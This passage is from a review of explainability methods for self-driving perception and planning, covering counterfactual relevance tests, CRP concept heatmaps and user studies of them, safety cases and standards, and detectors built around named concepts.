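Here $\Delta v$ is the change in planned speed, and ADE is the average distance between the old and new paths. An object counts as relevant if $R$ is greater than 1. For example, if removing a slow car raises the planned speed from 8 to 13 m/s, $R$ is at least 2.5. The two constants are necessary because just reordering the objects in the list can change PlanT's plan.

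The researchers then checked whether PlanT's attention weights identified the same objects. On straight roads with one lane in each direction, the most sensitive setting found 98.3% of the relevant objects in scenes that had only one. On straight roads with several lanes and two relevant objects, it found 48.6%. In one intersection, the attention weights highlighted a car that was leaving, but not the car about to cross the vehicle's path. Attention weights are therefore a poor substitute for removing objects and comparing the plans.

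Removing objects can also give the wrong answer. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a vehicle waiting to turn left while two cars approach. If either car is removed, the vehicle still has to wait for the other, so neither appears relevant. The method instead starts with an empty road and adds one object at a time. Each car then forces the vehicle to stop, so both count as relevant.

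This solves the problem of the two cars but can miss objects that matter only in combination. A car in the next lane may not affect what the vehicle does on an otherwise empty road, but may prevent it from overtaking a slow lorry. Using both tests would catch more of these cases.

Lusvarghi and colleagues also trained a model to predict an object's relevance without running the planner each time. The model takes 0.9 milliseconds per object, or 27 milliseconds for 30 objects. They trained and tested it at a single simulated T-junction, so it would need much broader data before a car could use it.

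Both studies take the objects directly from a simulator and don't test a camera detector. A similar model could still help decide which detections to explain first. For example, a reflection mistaken for a car in the lane ahead could make the vehicle brake, so it would deserve attention before a parked car behind a fence.

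## Who gains transparency from these heatmaps?

Concept-conditional heatmaps are most useful to the engineers who build the detector, because they can follow up by switching off a channel, editing the image or retraining. Safety assessors, accident investigators, regulators and passengers mostly have other questions.

### Developers

Suppose a detector reports a cyclist on an empty red cycle lane. The heatmaps can show a developer that one channel supplied much of the score and that its relevance lay on the paint. Reference samples, the dataset images in which that channel was most relevant, help the developer name the channel's concept. The developer then knows which images to collect and which channel to test, but not how many other detections depend on red paint or how many cyclists the detector misses where there is no red paint.

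The developer also has to read the maps correctly, so the benefit depends on people as well as on the calculation.

### The user study of CRP

In September 2022, Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people could tell from an explanation that a network had relied on an irrelevant feature. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and required no knowledge of AI.

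The irrelevant feature was a black border, 9 pixels wide, around images of 224 by 224 pixels. The researchers fine-tuned two VGG-16 image classifiers. For one, they added the border only to training images from 30 classes, so that it helped to predict those classes. For the other, they added it to every training image, so it carried no information. They chose clear-cut test cases, in which cropping out the border lowered the class logit by at least 20% in the first network and by less than 2% in the second.

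Each participant saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected each prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five methods. One group saw CRP explanations, and the other four saw ordinary heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one) or SHAP (which hides different combinations of image regions).

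| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Participants were significantly more accurate with CRP than with any other method, including ordinary LRP. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident but barely did better than guessing, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants rated CRP lowest for clarity, perhaps because its explanations contain much more information.

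The result is good evidence that CRP explanations can help non-experts, but the heatmaps may not account for all of the benefit. The CRP group saw four concepts per image, each with a heatmap, reference samples and a suggested name. A program generated the names, and the researchers edited them where they thought necessary. If a name mentioned a border, a participant would hardly have needed the heatmap. The study did not test the names, samples and heatmaps separately.

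The participants also knew which feature to look for. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge and differences in the participants' expertise may have affected the result. The study involved no object detectors or driving images.

With CRP, participants recognised 89.1% of the cases in which the border mattered, but they also said it mattered in 27.4% of the cases in which it did not. If a developer checked 100 detections, 10 of which depend on a background clue, and made errors at the same rates, they would correctly flag about 9 and wrongly flag about 25, so roughly three quarters of the flags would be false. The developer could then switch off the channel or change the background to find out which flags were correct.

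### Biases that nobody has pointed out

A developer looking for an unknown bias has a harder task than someone checking for a black border. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examined this difference with 200 participants, who rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible misleading clues. The explanations included gradient heatmaps and TCAV, which uses concept activation vectors, and a control condition had no explanation. The researchers doubt that such explanations reveal a clue the user doesn't already know about, but they did not test CRP.

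Explanations also need to help users more than seeing the model's inputs and predictions alone. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) compared concept-based explanations with a baseline that showed only various inputs and the model's predictions. They generated artificial images so that they knew which attributes the model used, and asked 240 participants to identify those attributes. Participants did better with the baseline than with the concept-based explanations. Achtibat and colleagues had no such baseline, so their study shows that CRP was better than four kinds of heatmap, but not that people needed a heatmap at all. For a detector, the baseline could be a set of street scenes with and without red cycle lanes, each shown with the resulting detections.

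People can also fail to object when they see that a model uses the background. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 participants photographs of people near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI's decision on whether each situation was dangerous. Five other photographs served as the explanation. If all five shared the original's background, this meant that the AI was using the background. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity raises doubts about whether an AI will recognise other images.

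Participants then rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100. The table compares explanations in which a feature always matched the original photograph with those in which it varied.

| Feature | Always the same | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The ratings should have been lower when the background was always the same, but they were slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only five of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones and 40 showed little preference. Müller's earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), similarly found that participants preferred precise concepts and did not distinguish useful generalisations from wrong representations.

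These participants saw whole photographs without heatmaps. A concept-conditional heatmap would highlight the background, which might make the AI's reliance on it easier to notice. The participants would still have to recognise that reliance as a fault, and rating an AI's performance is a different task from searching for its faults. A test with detector engineers would be more informative for driving.

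The amount of information is another difficulty. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) had 125 participants recognise concepts and predict a model's output from explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Covering 80% of the attribution for one detection in one YOLOv6 layer would take about 91 channels, far more than the 32 concepts in the study's longest explanations.

### Safety assessors

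A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim, such as "the car avoids pedestrians", into narrower claims that an assessor can check.

In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) builds such an argument around a chain of causes. A detector has a weakness, such as poor generalisation. Unfamiliar conditions expose it, the detector misses a pedestrian, and the driving system may fail as a result. Heatmaps could provide evidence about the initial weakness.

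Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a detector finds cyclists equally well on red lanes and ordinary roads. If the heatmaps show high relevance on red paint, the assessor has a reason to doubt the claim and can ask for a test. The heatmaps alone would not refute the claim, but the test would if the detector missed many more cyclists once the paint was gone.

Heatmaps that show no reliance on the background cannot prove the claim either. Suppose the assessor examines 300 randomly chosen detections and finds no such reliance. Even if every map is faithful and the assessor reads them all correctly, a reliance that affects 1% of detections would be absent from such a sample about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). A sample of detections also contains no missed cyclists, and it covers only the roads and weather in the recordings.

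Heatmaps can still strengthen a safety case as a record of how the developers looked for problems. The record could list the concepts they found, the tests they ran and the changes they made. The assessor would then judge each change by the miss rates before and after it.

### Standards, regulators and the law

Two international standards cover different causes of danger in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug that prevents the detector from processing an image. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when the detector processes an image without malfunctioning but misses a pedestrian at dusk.

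Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ISO 26262 was not developed for systems that learn from data. ISO 21448 requires a measurable acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard, but does not define these for AI. A miss rate for cyclists could serve as such a criterion, but it is hard to see how a heatmap could. ISO/PAS 8800, which deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, was still in development at the time, but ISO has since published it.

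Kuznietsov and colleagues also found no published requirements specifically for AI in automated driving, so they started from general guidelines. The European Commission's ethics guidelines call for transparency and accountability, and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also lists "explainable and interpretable". In *Explainability*, their guidance for the automotive industry, Omeiza and Kunze consider existing regulations on explanation too general because the regulations don't specify what each technology must explain and to whom.

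A regulator could use heatmaps to question a manufacturer's account of what its detector relies on, but they don't show how often the detector fails or whether that rate is acceptable. Transparency can also take other forms, such as test results, event logs and descriptions of the training data, so a general call for transparency does not oblige manufacturers to produce heatmaps. Whether they have a specific duty to explain depends on the current wording of the ISO standards, the EU AI Act and the UN rules on automated driving.

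### Accident investigators

After an accident, an investigator wants to know what the car detected, what it did in response and whether a different response would have prevented the harm. If the car braked for a vehicle that wasn't there, a concept-conditional heatmap could show that the false detection came from a reflection. But if the car hit a pedestrian it had not detected, there may be no suitable box for the heatmap to explain.

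An investigator can compute the heatmaps afterwards from the recorded image, but needs the exact version of the network and any other input it used, such as earlier video frames. Omeiza and Kunze report that the UK's National Physical Laboratory recommends that investigators be able to interrogate automated decision-making systems after an incident, and that key data from before, during and after an accident be stored. This data would make heatmaps possible, but the recommendation doesn't mention them.

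Investigators also can't tell from a heatmap alone who was responsible. Even if it shows that a detector relied on a reflection, they still have to find out whether the manufacturer knew of the problem and whether the planner or a human driver could have prevented the accident.

### Passengers and safety drivers

Passengers are more likely to ask why the car stopped than why it detected a van. In a user study that Omeiza and Kunze describe, participants who were told why the car had not done something else performed better than those given other kinds of explanation in every type of driving event except near misses. A heatmap doesn't provide this kind of explanation because it covers only the detection.

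Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested concept explanations on a real car at a closed site. They explained the motion planner, which chooses the car's path, by displaying the probabilities of concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle". In one test, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display instead indicated a stopped vehicle, although there was none. The car still stopped there after the researchers removed the cone, so the driver's explanation was wrong.

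The researchers then presented this and two other situations to 120 people online. Participants who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken belief than those who saw a generic explanation (average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46). This is strong evidence that concepts can correct a person's understanding of a self-driving car, but the explanations were short phrases about the planner, not heatmaps of a detector.

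In another of the situations, the car stopped safely for a cyclist, but the probability of the planner's "close to cyclist" concept stayed below 1%. The perception system had detected the cyclist, so a heatmap for that detection could have looked normal. But the planner had failed to take the cyclist into account and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. A separate rule-based system stopped the car. The driver noticed the low probability and rightly became more cautious.

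### Detectors built to be interpretable

Engineers can design a detector whose internal calculations are easier to interpret, instead of explaining a finished one. Advocates of this approach argue that it avoids relying on a separate explanation method, which may misrepresent the network.

Feifel first built a pedestrian detector that learned four vectors, called prototypes, and compared the activations at each position in the image with them. The prototypes separated pedestrians from the background, but Feifel found it hard to tell how they differed from one another. He therefore built a second detector with concepts chosen in advance: head, torso, arm and leg. During training, extra terms in the loss pull the activations for each body part towards that part's concept vector and push other activations away. The detector then labels a pixel as "leg" because its activations lie close to the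 "leg" vector.

To measure the loss in accuracy, Feifel compared this detector with a similar one that also labels body parts but has no concept vectors. Both used synthetic street scenes. The table shows the share of clearly visible pedestrians that each detector missed at a fixed number of false detections per image. "Ghosts" are false detections other than misplaced or wrongly sized boxes.

| Pedestrians and permitted errors | Ordinary detector | Concept-based detector |
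|---|---|---|
| Foreground, 0.1 ghosts per image | 2.26% | 2.06% |
| Foreground, 1 false detection of any kind | 1.73% | 1.92% |
| Background, 0.1 ghosts per image | 1.14% | 1.33% |
| Background, 1 false detection of any kind | 0.90% | 1.38% |

The concept-based detector did better in one comparison and worse in three, though most of the differences were small. Feifel reasonably concludes that interpretability does not necessarily reduce performance, but the table doesn't show a general improvement.

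The concepts had a clearer benefit when Feifel trained the detectors only on synthetic images and tested them on real Cityscapes images. The concept-based detector missed 9.98% of foreground pedestrians, averaged over several permitted numbers of ghost detections, and the ordinary one missed 11.74%. Further training on unlabelled real images reduced the rate to 3.09%. An ordinary detector trained on labelled real images reached 0.24%, so the concepts did not replace real labels.

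Feifel also measured how well the activations for body parts separated from those for the background, on a scale from −1 to 1. The concept-based detector scored 0.85 and the ordinary one 0.52. He proposes using such measurements as evidence in a safety case because the training method is designed to produce this separation, and an assessor can check whether it did. The measurements can also show whether the separation persists when images are altered. In a stricter version, changing the hue lowered the score by 0.11, while changing the brightness had no effect.

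One advantage of this approach over L-CRP is that Feifel tested it on pedestrian detection in street scenes. But good separation doesn't show that a detection depends only on body parts. The detector predicts boxes separately, and simple rules then compare them with the labelled body parts. No part of the network assembles a pedestrian from a head, a torso and limbs. The activations for "leg" may also depend on the surrounding road, and the detector has no concept for red paint that would reveal this.

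It is also unclear how much people gain from such designs. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby et al., 2025) reviews work on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and base their decisions only on those concepts. Furby and colleagues found no earlier study showing that these models are more interpretable than standard networks, or that people improved the joint human-machine result by correcting the concepts.

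The main practical drawback of interpretable designs is that engineers must choose and label the concepts and then train the detector around them. Achtibat and colleagues object that such designs need special architectures, data, labels or training methods, and don't help with the conventional networks still in wide use. CRP can explain almost any finished network without retraining. This is a strong reason for a carmaker that already has a detector to use CRP, but a weaker one for a company about to train a new detector.

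Kenny and colleagues' planner is a compromise between the two approaches. They kept most of a trained network unchanged and replaced its last layer with a layer of named concepts, followed by a new output layer. The planner's choices depended on those concepts, and its driving scores changed by less than 1%. But the concept layer had a precision of only 23%, so most of the concepts it predicted did not match the labels. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the planner's decision and still describe the road incorrectly.

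Engineers could also apply L-CRP to a detector like Feifel's. The body-part concepts would give them names to start from, and the heatmaps could show whether the activations for "leg" came from the leg or from the road beneath it.
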